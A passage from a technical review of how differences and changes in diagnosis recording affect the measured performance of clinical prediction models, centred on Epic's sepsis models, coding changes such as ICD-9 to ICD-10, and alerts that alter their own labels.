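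In both cases, and in a third about pen marks on photographs of moles, the site affects the inputs or the selection of patients. None deals with an outcome that two hospitals record differently. The same kind of graph can represent hospitals A and B, with one arrow from the true condition D to the recorded label Y and another from the site to Y. The graph shows that dropping unstable inputs or reweighting patients to match B's won't solve the problem, because the site affects the label after the disease has developed. The developer needs the label's sensitivity and specificity at each hospital, which a graph can't provide. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that professional norms and ways of organising work may resist formal description, and such norms may account for much of the difference between an 80% hospital and a 40% one.

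## Results when models were used at other hospitals

Butler and colleagues imagined a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. A real counterpart, which has been tested extensively, is the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software accounted for 42% of the US acute care market in 2024. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour as a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital chose.

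### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests, but 0.63 in an independent test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, published by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues in 2021. There, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

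Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted a stay as a case if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh objected that Epic's label covered only the sepsis doctors had recognised, whereas "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". Singh also said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the teams differed over what sepsis is and when it starts.

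Random errors in Michigan's labels are unlikely to explain the fall. Suppose the model's true AUROC is 0.80 and 7% of patients have sepsis. If the labels missed half of those cases at random, the formula used earlier for hospitals A and B gives a measured AUROC of 0.79. The measured AUROC would fall to 0.63 only if more than half of the patients labelled as having sepsis did not have it.

Errors related to the score can have a larger effect, and here they probably inflated Epic's own accuracy figure. Doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics. The first model used antibiotics as an input, so the order raised the score, and the same suspicion made a sepsis bill more likely. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the patient got neither the antibiotics nor the bill, and a low score counted as a correct prediction. The real drop in accuracy at Michigan may therefore be smaller than it appears.

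### Scores from before and after treatment

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) changed only which scores counted, keeping the hospital, patients and sepsis labels the same. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and took the highest score in each period. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about what doctors had ordered.

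| Scores counted | AUROC, Epic | Sepsis cases with an Epic alert | AUROC, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | Not reported |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 0.60 |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 0.51 |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (which rises in severe illness) before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Many of the model's correct alerts were therefore about patients whom doctors were already treating.

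The AUROC dropped by 0.25 between the first two rows, more than the difference between Epic's published figures and the 2021 result. Before attributing that difference to recording, one would have to show that both were calculated from scores in the same part of the stay.

The comparison model's performance also fell when only scores from before treatment counted, by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The comparison model never used doctors' orders, so some of Epic's drop must come from the difficulty of predicting earlier with less data. The scoring method may also have lowered both models' results. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, whereas the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more chances to reach a high score, unless a treatment order ended their series of scores early.

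If an evaluation counts only scores from before patients meet the criteria, antibiotic orders help this model more at a hospital where doctors place them at the first suspicion than at one where they wait. Local treatment habits can therefore change the measured AUROC even if the two hospitals have identical patients and perfect labels.

### Differences within a network and within a hospital

Comparing hospitals in the same network removes some of these differences. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study by Patrick Lyons and co-workers that made such a comparison, using more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis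 is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

That explanation is plausible and doesn't involve recording. But the amount of sepsis a hospital reports also depends on how readily its doctors look for infection, and doctors at hospitals that treat many cancer patients probably look harder. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because it includes only nine hospitals, and sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses tend to occur together.

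*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined these nine hospitals with two other studies, for a total of 922,754 patients or encounters. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, was 99.7%. With samples this large, chance explains almost none of the variation, so the percentage shows that the hospitals really differed, but not by how much or why.

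*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* provides better evidence that differences between patients matter, because its sepsis labels were unusually good: a team of experts had confirmed every case as it happened. Simple scores with fixed rules still separated patients with and without sepsis less well in some departments than in others, though machine-learning models held up better. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care, where most patients have abnormal results anyway. Part of that gap may reflect the number of patients in each department.

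### The rebuilt model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can retune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The original had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one 0.82 to 0.92, with an improvement at every site. Because the patients and labels were the same for both versions, the improvement comes from the new software and its local tuning. The differences between sites are harder to explain:

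| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC, new model | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

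Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital. Michigan and Oregon, the two large referral centres, had more hospital-acquired infections, and their patients stayed longer.

The excluded patients met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores at that point because they are unreliable. The number of cases this removes depends partly on how quickly the hospital draws and processes blood. At Michigan it removed almost a third, so the Michigan and Emory AUROCs were calculated on different selections of sepsis cases.

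A threshold score of 14 at Michigan identified the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, although both hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss most of its cases.

#### One definition, four sets of doctors

All four sites defined sepsis by the same research criteria, Sepsis-3. A patient counted as a case if doctors had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics, and if the patient's organ function had worsened by at least two points on the standard SOFA scale. This definition avoids differences in billing, but it still depends on doctors' decisions about who gets the culture and the antibiotics.

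Patients with sepsis who don't get both are labeled as not having it, so any alert for them counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their labels leave out untreated sepsis and that automated labels don't always agree with doctors who review the chart. They don't estimate how many cases each site missed.

An alert can also lead to a recorded case of sepsis by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires. To check for this, the researchers compared recorded sepsis rates before and after the new model went live, and found no significant change. This is fairly reassuring about the switch to the new model, but all four sites had already been using alerts from the original model, so both periods could include cases that alerts had helped to create.

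The new model relies less on treatment that has already begun. Its AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when calculated using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

#### Without local tuning

Every site in that study had tuned the model, so the results can't show how well it works at a hospital that uses it without tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Staff did not see the scores, so alerts could not have influenced the labels. Measured by AUROC, the model performed as well as it had at Epic's own validation sites (0.86, against 0.83 to 0.86).

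The model did poorly by another measure in the same study. To get the AUROC of 0.86, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. They then tested the model in a way closer to what a doctor faces, by checking at each hour of the stay whether a high recent score meant that sepsis would follow within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 by the first method. When they also silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

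When Wong and colleagues evaluated individual scores for predicting sepsis within 12 hours, the AUROC dropped less at the four health systems, to between 0.75 and 0.85. However, Tuttle and colleagues used a different method. They calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which removes the fairly easy comparison between patients who have just arrived and those who have been stable for days.

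The two papers also defined the outcome differently, although both call it Sepsis-3. Tuttle and colleagues measured organ problems with a quick bedside version of the SOFA scale, whereas Wong and colleagues used the full scale, which includes blood results. Someone comparing the papers might assume the outcome was the same and attribute any difference in results to the hospitals.

### The same scores under three definitions of sepsis

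*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how changing the label affects a model's measured performance. The team trained the new model with Sepsis-3 labels on earlier patients at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, then ran it silently there for almost six months in 2024. They evaluated the same scores from 198,494 encounters against Sepsis-3, the rules Medicare uses for reporting hospital quality, and the CDC's surveillance definition.

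| | Sepsis-3 | Medicare | CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, patients admitted after planned surgery | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Changing the definition changed the overall AUROC by 0.09, about as much as it varied across the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues. Among surgical patients the difference was 0.31, although only 55 cases in that group met the Medicare definition. The model performed best on a definition it had not been trained on, so a good result at a new hospital doesn't prove that the label there matches the one used in training.

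The definitions differ in when sepsis starts as well as in which patients they count. Only scores from before the starting time enter the calculation, so some of the 0.09 may be a milder version of the timing effect that Kamran and colleagues found.

The table also shows how much the results depend on which patients are in the test. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. Most of them were at very low risk and easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The 2021 Michigan test covered only hospital stays, so comparing its 0.63 with the new model's 0.82 to 0.92 exaggerates the improvement. The comparison of both versions on the same encounters is fairer.

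In another test of the original model, cited by Dutta and colleagues, Cull and co-workers found an AUROC of 0.83 when they used diagnosis codes to define sepsis. This is as high as the best of Epic's own figures, which were also based on codes. The result is consistent with the model being good at predicting a coded diagnosis, but differences in the hospital and patients may also explain it.

This experiment applied three rules to one set of records, so it did not measure label drift between hospitals. That would require applying the same rule at several hospitals. The researchers reviewed 35 patient records to confirm that their queries and definitions worked correctly, but 35 records are too few to estimate how many cases each definition missed.

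### Changing the database or the diagnosis rule

Sepsis is hard to define, so it may not be typical. Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025), in *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, ran a similar experiment with nine other outcomes, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis. They used seven databases: five of insurance claims (four American and one Japanese), one of US health records and one of German primary care. For each outcome they tried three ways of choosing the patients and three or four rules for recognising the disease, such as accepting any relevant diagnosis code or only codes from a hospital stay.

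This produced 475 models, each predicting a first occurrence within a year. The researchers tested every model on the other combinations for the same outcome and focused on the 237 models whose training data contained at least 1,000 cases.

The AUROC generally changed little when the diagnosis rule or the choice of patients changed, but it was unstable when the database changed. Calibration was unstable when any of the three changed, and an individual patient's predicted risk could vary widely between models.

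This fits the arithmetic for hospitals A and B, where recording half as many cases harmed calibration far more than ranking. The three sepsis definitions affected the AUROC more, probably because they selected rather different patients and start times.

Recording may affect ranking more than the comparison of rules suggests, because all the rules searched the same codes and so missed any heart attack that nobody coded or that another hospital treated. Differences in which heart attacks are missing appear only when the database changes, and other things change with it. A German general practice and an American insurer have different patients and different information about them, and the list of more than 19,000 possible inputs varied between databases. Reps and colleagues name the mix of patients, the meaning and availability of inputs, the moment of prediction and errors in the outcome as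 possible reasons for a loss of performance. Their experiment can't show how much each contributes.

### Models that lost little

Delphi-2M predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. It learns from the order and timing of people's diagnoses, much as a language model learns from words. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and applied it unchanged to 1.9 million people in Danish registers. The average AUROC across diseases was about 0.67 in Denmark and about 0.69 in a comparable test on later UK Biobank data.

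The researchers found that the model had also learned patterns from the way UK Biobank collects its data. Participants' diagnoses come from hospitals, general practices and their own reports, and not everyone has data from all three. Sepsis, for example, appears mostly in hospital records, so the model predicts a higher rate of sepsis when there is evidence that a person's data come from a hospital. Danish registers also rely on hospital diagnoses, which could help a model keep its AUROC there, so a small loss doesn't show that the model learned only about disease.

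Duke University's Sepsis Watch model also seems to have worked well outside its original hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Wong and colleagues cite this test as one of several with generally better results than those of the new Epic model. Epic's model also performs best in emergency departments, so the setting may explain part of the advantage.

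Epic's model for unplanned readmission had a pooled AUROC of 0.70 in the meta-analysis, across 145,595 patients or stays, slightly below the 0.73 at the one site where Epic had reported results. Hospitals usually don't have records of all their patients' readmissions elsewhere, so a small change in AUROC could hide a larger difference in how many readmissions each hospital recorded.

The same review is evidence against blaming the recording of diagnoses for every drop in performance. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which estimates the risk of death, had a pooled AUROC of 0.76, also below the range Epic had published. Hospitals can miss deaths that happen after discharge, but recording a known death doesn't require a doctor's diagnosis or a coder's judgment. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested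 its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can adapt to local differences.

### How much of the loss comes from recording

| Test | Outcome definition | AUROC at home | AUROC elsewhere | Compared label recording between hospitals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Epic sepsis model, Michigan, 2021 | Billing codes at home, clinical criteria at Michigan | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | No |
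| Original Epic sepsis model, pooled studies | Varied | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | No |
| New Epic sepsis model, Wong and colleagues | Sepsis-3, full SOFA scale | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92, tuned locally | No, only sepsis rates before and after launch |
| New Epic sepsis model, Tuttle and colleagues | Sepsis-3, bedside scale | 0.83–0.86 | 0.86 per patient, untuned | No |
| New Epic sepsis model, Dutta and colleagues | Three definitions | 0.84–0.88 for Sepsis-3 | 0.85–0.94, trained locally | No, but compared definitions |
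| Epic readmission model, pooled studies | Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | No |
| 475 models, Reps and colleagues | Three or four code rules per disease | Varied | Stable under a new rule, unstable in a new database | No, but compared rules |
| Delphi-2M, Denmark | Recorded diagnoses | About 0.69 | About 0.67 | No |

None of these tests measured recording sensitivity or specificity at both the original and the new hospitals, so they can't show how much of any loss in performance was due to label drift. They do show that the choice of label can change a model's measured performance as much as a move to another health system can. Measured performance can also change by that much or more depending on whether the test includes people who went home from the emergency department, whether it counts scores from after treatment, and whether researchers evaluate each patient or each score. Local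 tuning, the speed of the laboratory and the years between training and testing make the cause of a loss even harder to identify.

The table compares AUROCs, which may barely change when labels drift, as the example of hospitals A and B showed. Calibration changes more, but poorer recording and a real drop in disease can change it in the same way.

To tell how much of a model's drop in performance at a second hospital comes from differences in how the hospitals record diagnoses, researchers would need to run the unchanged model at both hospitals, count the same part of each stay, and have the same reviewers apply one definition to a random sample of charts from each. They could then compare the drop measured against the reviewers' diagnoses with the drop measured against the recorded ones. Chart review would still miss disease that nobody had looked for.

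## Changes in recording over time

Diagnosis labels can change over time even at the hospital where a model was built. Doctors get better at looking for a disease, insurers change what they pay for, and hospitals replace their software, but the model still uses patterns learned from older records.

### Sepsis codes from 2009 to 2014

In insurance claims, sepsis once appeared to be becoming much more common and much less deadly in US hospitals. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) checked this against clinical data from 7.8 million adult hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. The researchers adjusted the trends for changes in which hospitals contributed data and in patients' age, sex and ethnicity.

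The researchers counted sepsis using clinical criteria and, for comparison, the hospitals' own codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. Under the clinical criteria, a patient had sepsis if doctors had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or was transferred), and if an organ had started to fail at about the same time.

| Change per year, 2009–2014 | Clinical criteria | Sepsis codes |
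|---|---|---|
| Share of hospital stays with sepsis | +0.6% | +10.3% |
| Share of sepsis patients who died in hospital | −3.3% | −7.0% |
| Share who died or went to a hospice | −1.3% | −4.5% |

Over five years, these rates amount to a 63% rise in coded sepsis and a 3% rise in sepsis defined by clinical criteria. The 3% rise and the 1.3% yearly fall in deaths and hospice discharges could both be due to chance.

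Hospitals had become more likely to give a sepsis code to patients who met the clinical criteria, with the share coded rising from 24.9% to 30.5%. That is only about a fifth more, so much of the growth in sepsis codes must have come from patients who did not meet the criteria. Rhee and colleagues think doctors were recognising milder cases, which would also explain why deaths fell faster among coded patients. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites greater awareness of sepsis, payments that reward codes for more severe illness, and the introduction of the two sepsis codes in 2002. AI scribes and coding software may now be changing how other diagnoses are recorded in a similar way.

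Doctors who read 510 charts for the study found that the codes identified 32% of sepsis cases, while the clinical criteria identified 70%. About three-quarters of the coded patients had sepsis. The study doesn't report these figures by year, so we can't tell from them whether the later codes were more or less accurate than the earlier ones.

Suppose a developer trained a model to predict death among patients with a sepsis code, using 2009 data in which 30% of them died. By 2014 the figure would be about 21%. The model would then overpredict deaths by more than 40%, unless its other inputs showed that the newer patients were less ill. The hospital might conclude that its care had improved greatly. Some of the improvement may have been real, since hospital deaths also fell among patients who met the clinical criteria, but more patients were also going to hospices to die.

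Clinical criteria can drift too. Doctors were ordering more lactate tests, and when Rhee and colleagues included raised lactate as a sign of organ failure in their criteria, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year. They had expected this and left lactate out of the main analysis.

Coding doesn't always become more thorough over time. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that sepsis rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018 in clinical data, but appeared to fall by 2.9% and 4.0% a year under two code-based methods. A developer who assumed that coding had become more thorough in Hong Kong, as it had in the United States, would have corrected the labels in the wrong direction.

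### New software, new codes and a new formula

Sepsis coding changed gradually, but a technical change can alter a model's inputs or labels overnight. In 2008 the Boston hospital behind the MIMIC databases replaced its intensive care record system, and the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. A model that identifies measurements by these numbers would treat heart rate as missing and item 220045 as an unknown measurement.

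The public version of the data hides the year of care to protect patients' privacy, so most developers had trained and tested their models on a random mix of years. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real years for 21,877 intensive care stays. They trained models to predict death in intensive care from the first day's data, using all earlier years for training and the next year for testing, as a hospital would have to.

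With the raw item numbers, the AUROC of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, dropped by as much as 0.29. When clinical experts sorted the 181 raw items into 68 groups, so that both heart rate items counted as heart rate, the largest drop was 0.06. Death means the same thing in both systems, so this was signal drift and not a change in the outcome label. Retraining every year did not prevent the drop, because the data from before the switch did not contain the new item numbers. Most models that used raw items also did not recover quickly afterwards.

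#### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

In October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth. The code for type 2 diabetes, for example, changed from one beginning with 250 to one beginning with E11. A model that uses only the old codes will miss diabetes in every new patient who has it.

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a technical supplement to a STAT News investigation, measured the effect on sepsis prediction. The researchers couldn't obtain the commercial models from the companies Epic and Dascena, so they built their own with similar inputs. Epic's inputs included chronic illnesses, laboratory results and medicines, while Dascena's were just age and six vital signs. The researchers trained logistic regression models and recurrent neural networks, which process measurements in time order, on Boston intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and tested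 them on later patients.

| AUROC | Neural network, 2008–2010 | Neural network, 2017–2019 | Logistic regression, 2008–2010 | Logistic regression, 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs | 0.729 | 0.525 | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Epic's inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.671 | 0.715 | 0.633 |
| Dascena's inputs | 0.723 | 0.707 | 0.687 | 0.640 |

The accuracy of the neural network that used diagnosis codes fell to near chance, and leaving the codes out prevented most of this decline. Leaving them out made no difference for logistic regression, so the new codes can't explain its decline. A real hospital might have translated the codes or retrained the model, which the study did not account for.

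During these years, doctors took fewer samples for culture in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. The Sepsis-3 label relies on cultures and antibiotics, so a patient in 2009 and an equally ill patient in 2018 could have different recorded onset times. Clinicians told the researchers that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships might have changed its mix of patients and therefore its testing habits.

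#### When the kidney formula changed

When laboratories change the formula for a test, records of the same outcome can end up under two names. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) used data on 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and included an eGFR below 60 among its outcomes. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories switched from the MDRD formula for calculating eGFR to the CKD-EPI formula, and the database stored the results under different names.

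A model trained in 2017 to predict a low MDRD result could correctly identify someone with failing kidneys in 2018, but the prediction would count as wrong because the low result was now recorded as CKD-EPI. The 2017 model for low CKD-EPI results missed many of the 2018 cases because it had learned only from the few laboratories that switched early.

The database had six such outcomes because each formula came in several versions. Ji and colleagues merged them into one. The share of patients with a low result then stayed between 2.5% and 3.1% over the years, and the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 data. This repair was easy because the lost cases were still in the database under another name, but it would not recover cases that nobody had recorded.

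#### A thousand tests for change

The kidney outcomes were part of a much larger search covering 242 diagnoses, laboratory results and procedures. For each outcome and year, Ji and colleagues trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. They counted a shift if the newer model was clearly better. Checking only whether the old model's AUROC had dropped can mislead, because some years are easier to predict than others. For colonoscopies, the 2019 model had a higher AUROC in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better than the 2019 model in 2020.

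Of 1,010 tests, 98 (9.7%) found a shift, 62 of them in 2020. The pandemic therefore affected about a quarter of the outcomes, whereas in earlier years about 5% of the tests found a shift. In 2020, claims with a diagnosis of diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol became less common, while prescriptions for the main drugs for these conditions became more common. Patients evidently still had these illnesses but were seeing doctors less often.

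In 93.0% of the tests, the researchers found at least one group of patients affected by a shift. Their program searched for the patients whose outcomes the old model predicted worst, and it could use the outcome itself to define the group, so the figure doesn't mean that most patients received worse predictions.

Ji and colleagues attribute at least one of the shifts to payment rules. In 2019 the share of heart failure patients with a claim for an inpatient consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, which they say happened because Medicare no longer covered these consultations. Claims alone can't show whether specialists saw fewer patients or billed their visits differently.

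### Models followed after launch

These technical changes are in the past, but models still deteriorate. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation put them into use. Nobody retrained them or changed their alert thresholds in that time. The table includes the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

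| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after six months or more | Slope before launch | Slope after six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes, predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the AUROC of the ward and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed the loss of calibration late.

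Calibration worsened mainly when more inputs were missing or late, and changes in patients' demographics had little to do with it. On the wards, the missing or late inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results and documentation. This suggests signal drift, but Kopanitsa took the outcomes from routine records without auditing them, so changes in how doctors recorded sepsis, for example, may also have contributed.

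A model can even rank patients better in later years while its predicted total becomes much less accurate. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) tested a model, trained on data from 2016 and 2017, that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, its AUROC rose from 0.860 in the training data to an average of 0.875 over 2018–2023, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is artificially low because the model had been fitted to those same patients. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. Admissions are hard to miss in a hospital's records, so under-recording of the outcome is unlikely to explain it.

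Some models lose performance faster. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a model trained on one year of data from Duke's health system lost 11.5% of its performance within two years. A method designed to anticipate future changes slowed the decline.

### Why some models last

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong intensive care data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data still had an AUROC of 0.85 for predicting death, compared with 0.88 for the model trained on 2017 data.

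Predicting a reliably recorded outcome such as death helps, but the inputs also have to keep their meaning. Some of Nestor and colleagues' models for predicting death failed badly when the item numbers changed. In Boston, models that used the experts' groups of measurements held up much better than those that used raw item numbers, and models that used only age and vital signs lost relatively little performance over a decade.

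Models that predict diagnoses can also appear stable. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* (2026) used health records from Catalonia to predict which people with depression would later be diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The C-statistic, a version of the AUROC that accounts for time, was 0.747 for patients from 2010–2015 and 0.741 for those from 2016–2019. The researchers regard this as evidence that the model works despite changing diagnostic practice. They may be right, but as with hospitals A and B, a uniform change in recording would have harmed calibration more than ranking, which is what the C-statistic measures. This seems to have happened in a study by Davis and co-workers, cited by Nestor and colleagues. Over nine years, models for kidney injury in hospital continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their calibration worsened.

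None of these studies was designed to test why some models stay accurate longer than others, so these explanations are tentative. The yearly tests by Ji and colleagues suggest that sudden failure is uncommon in normal times, although small changes could add up over several years.

### When the model changes its own labels

Once staff act on a model's predictions, their actions change the records later used to evaluate it. An alert can lead to a diagnosis that nobody would otherwise have made, which tends to make the model look better than it is. It can also lead to a treatment that prevents the predicted event, which makes the model look worse.

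#### Alerts that lead to diagnoses

A team at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York assesses older patients for delirium with a structured bedside test. Before the hospital had a model, the team aimed to test every eligible patient once. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* (Friedman, Parchure and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when a model began to score patients daily and the team prioritized those with high scores.

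| Thirteen-month period | 2018–2019, no model | 2023–2024, with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an assessment | 3,992 | 3,031 |
| Admissions with delirium found | 184 (4.6%) | 519 (17.1%) |

The team found nearly three times as many delirium cases with a quarter fewer admissions to assess. That is useful, though the model may not explain the whole increase, since the later patients were sicker and the two periods were five years apart. But a developer who used these assessments as labels would think that delirium had become almost four times as common.

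The model's accuracy also seemed to improve, from an AUROC of 0.82 in testing to 0.94 in live use. The live figure covers 19,615 admissions, and the published sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value imply that about 540 of them counted as delirium. This is close to the 519 cases found among the 3,031 assessed admissions, so the researchers apparently classified most unassessed patients as not having delirium. Low-scoring patients whose delirium the team missed would then count as correct predictions. The AUROC of 0.94 is therefore probably too high, but we can't tell by how much without assessments of a random sample of these patients.

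#### Alerts that prevent the outcome

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of those 40 from deteriorating.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the other 900 | 10 | 10 |
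| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Share of events that the model flagged | 80% | 67% |

When a model's alerts lead to treatment that prevents the predicted events, its measured performance drops. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this for a model whose true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured positive predictive value was about 65% below. A true positive predictive value of 40% would therefore be measured as 14%. The size of the error depends on how well the treatment works, so these figures won't apply to every hospital.

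Retraining on such data can undo the benefit. In the example above, a new model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the flagged ones. If the hospital treats only people with a risk above 30%, it would stop treating these patients, and treatment would no longer prevent their events.

Scotland's health service may face this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency admissions. GPs could already see and act on the third version when researchers developed the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* acknowledges that this could be a problem for the fourth version. If a GP used the third version to keep a frail patient out of hospital, the fourth might rate such patients as low risk after training on that patient's records.

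The same sepsis alert can have both effects. It may add recorded cases, but by prompting early antibiotics, it may also prevent organ failure in another patient, who then never becomes a case. If the two effects roughly cancelled out, recorded sepsis would stay steady, as it did when Wong and colleagues checked the new Epic model.

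## Detecting distorted labels and drift

A hospital can't check its labels just by comparing the number of recorded cases with last year's, because missed and false diagnoses can cancel out and leave the total steady. Before a model goes into use, developers can compare the labels with other evidence. Afterwards, they mostly have to infer problems from changes in the model's inputs, predictions and apparent accuracy.

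### Comparing codes with other evidence

The easiest check uses data the hospital already has. At each site, the developer compares the diagnosis codes with a separate sign of the disease, such as a blood result, a prescription or a treatment. If few patients with the sign have the code, staff are probably missing diagnoses or not coding them. If few patients with the code have the sign, some codes may be false.

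This kind of comparison revealed the missing platelet codes at SickKids. It also raised doubts about the rise in anaemia codes after childbirth, which occurred without a matching rise in transfusions. But every sign is imperfect. For example, doctors prescribe some diabetes drugs for other conditions.

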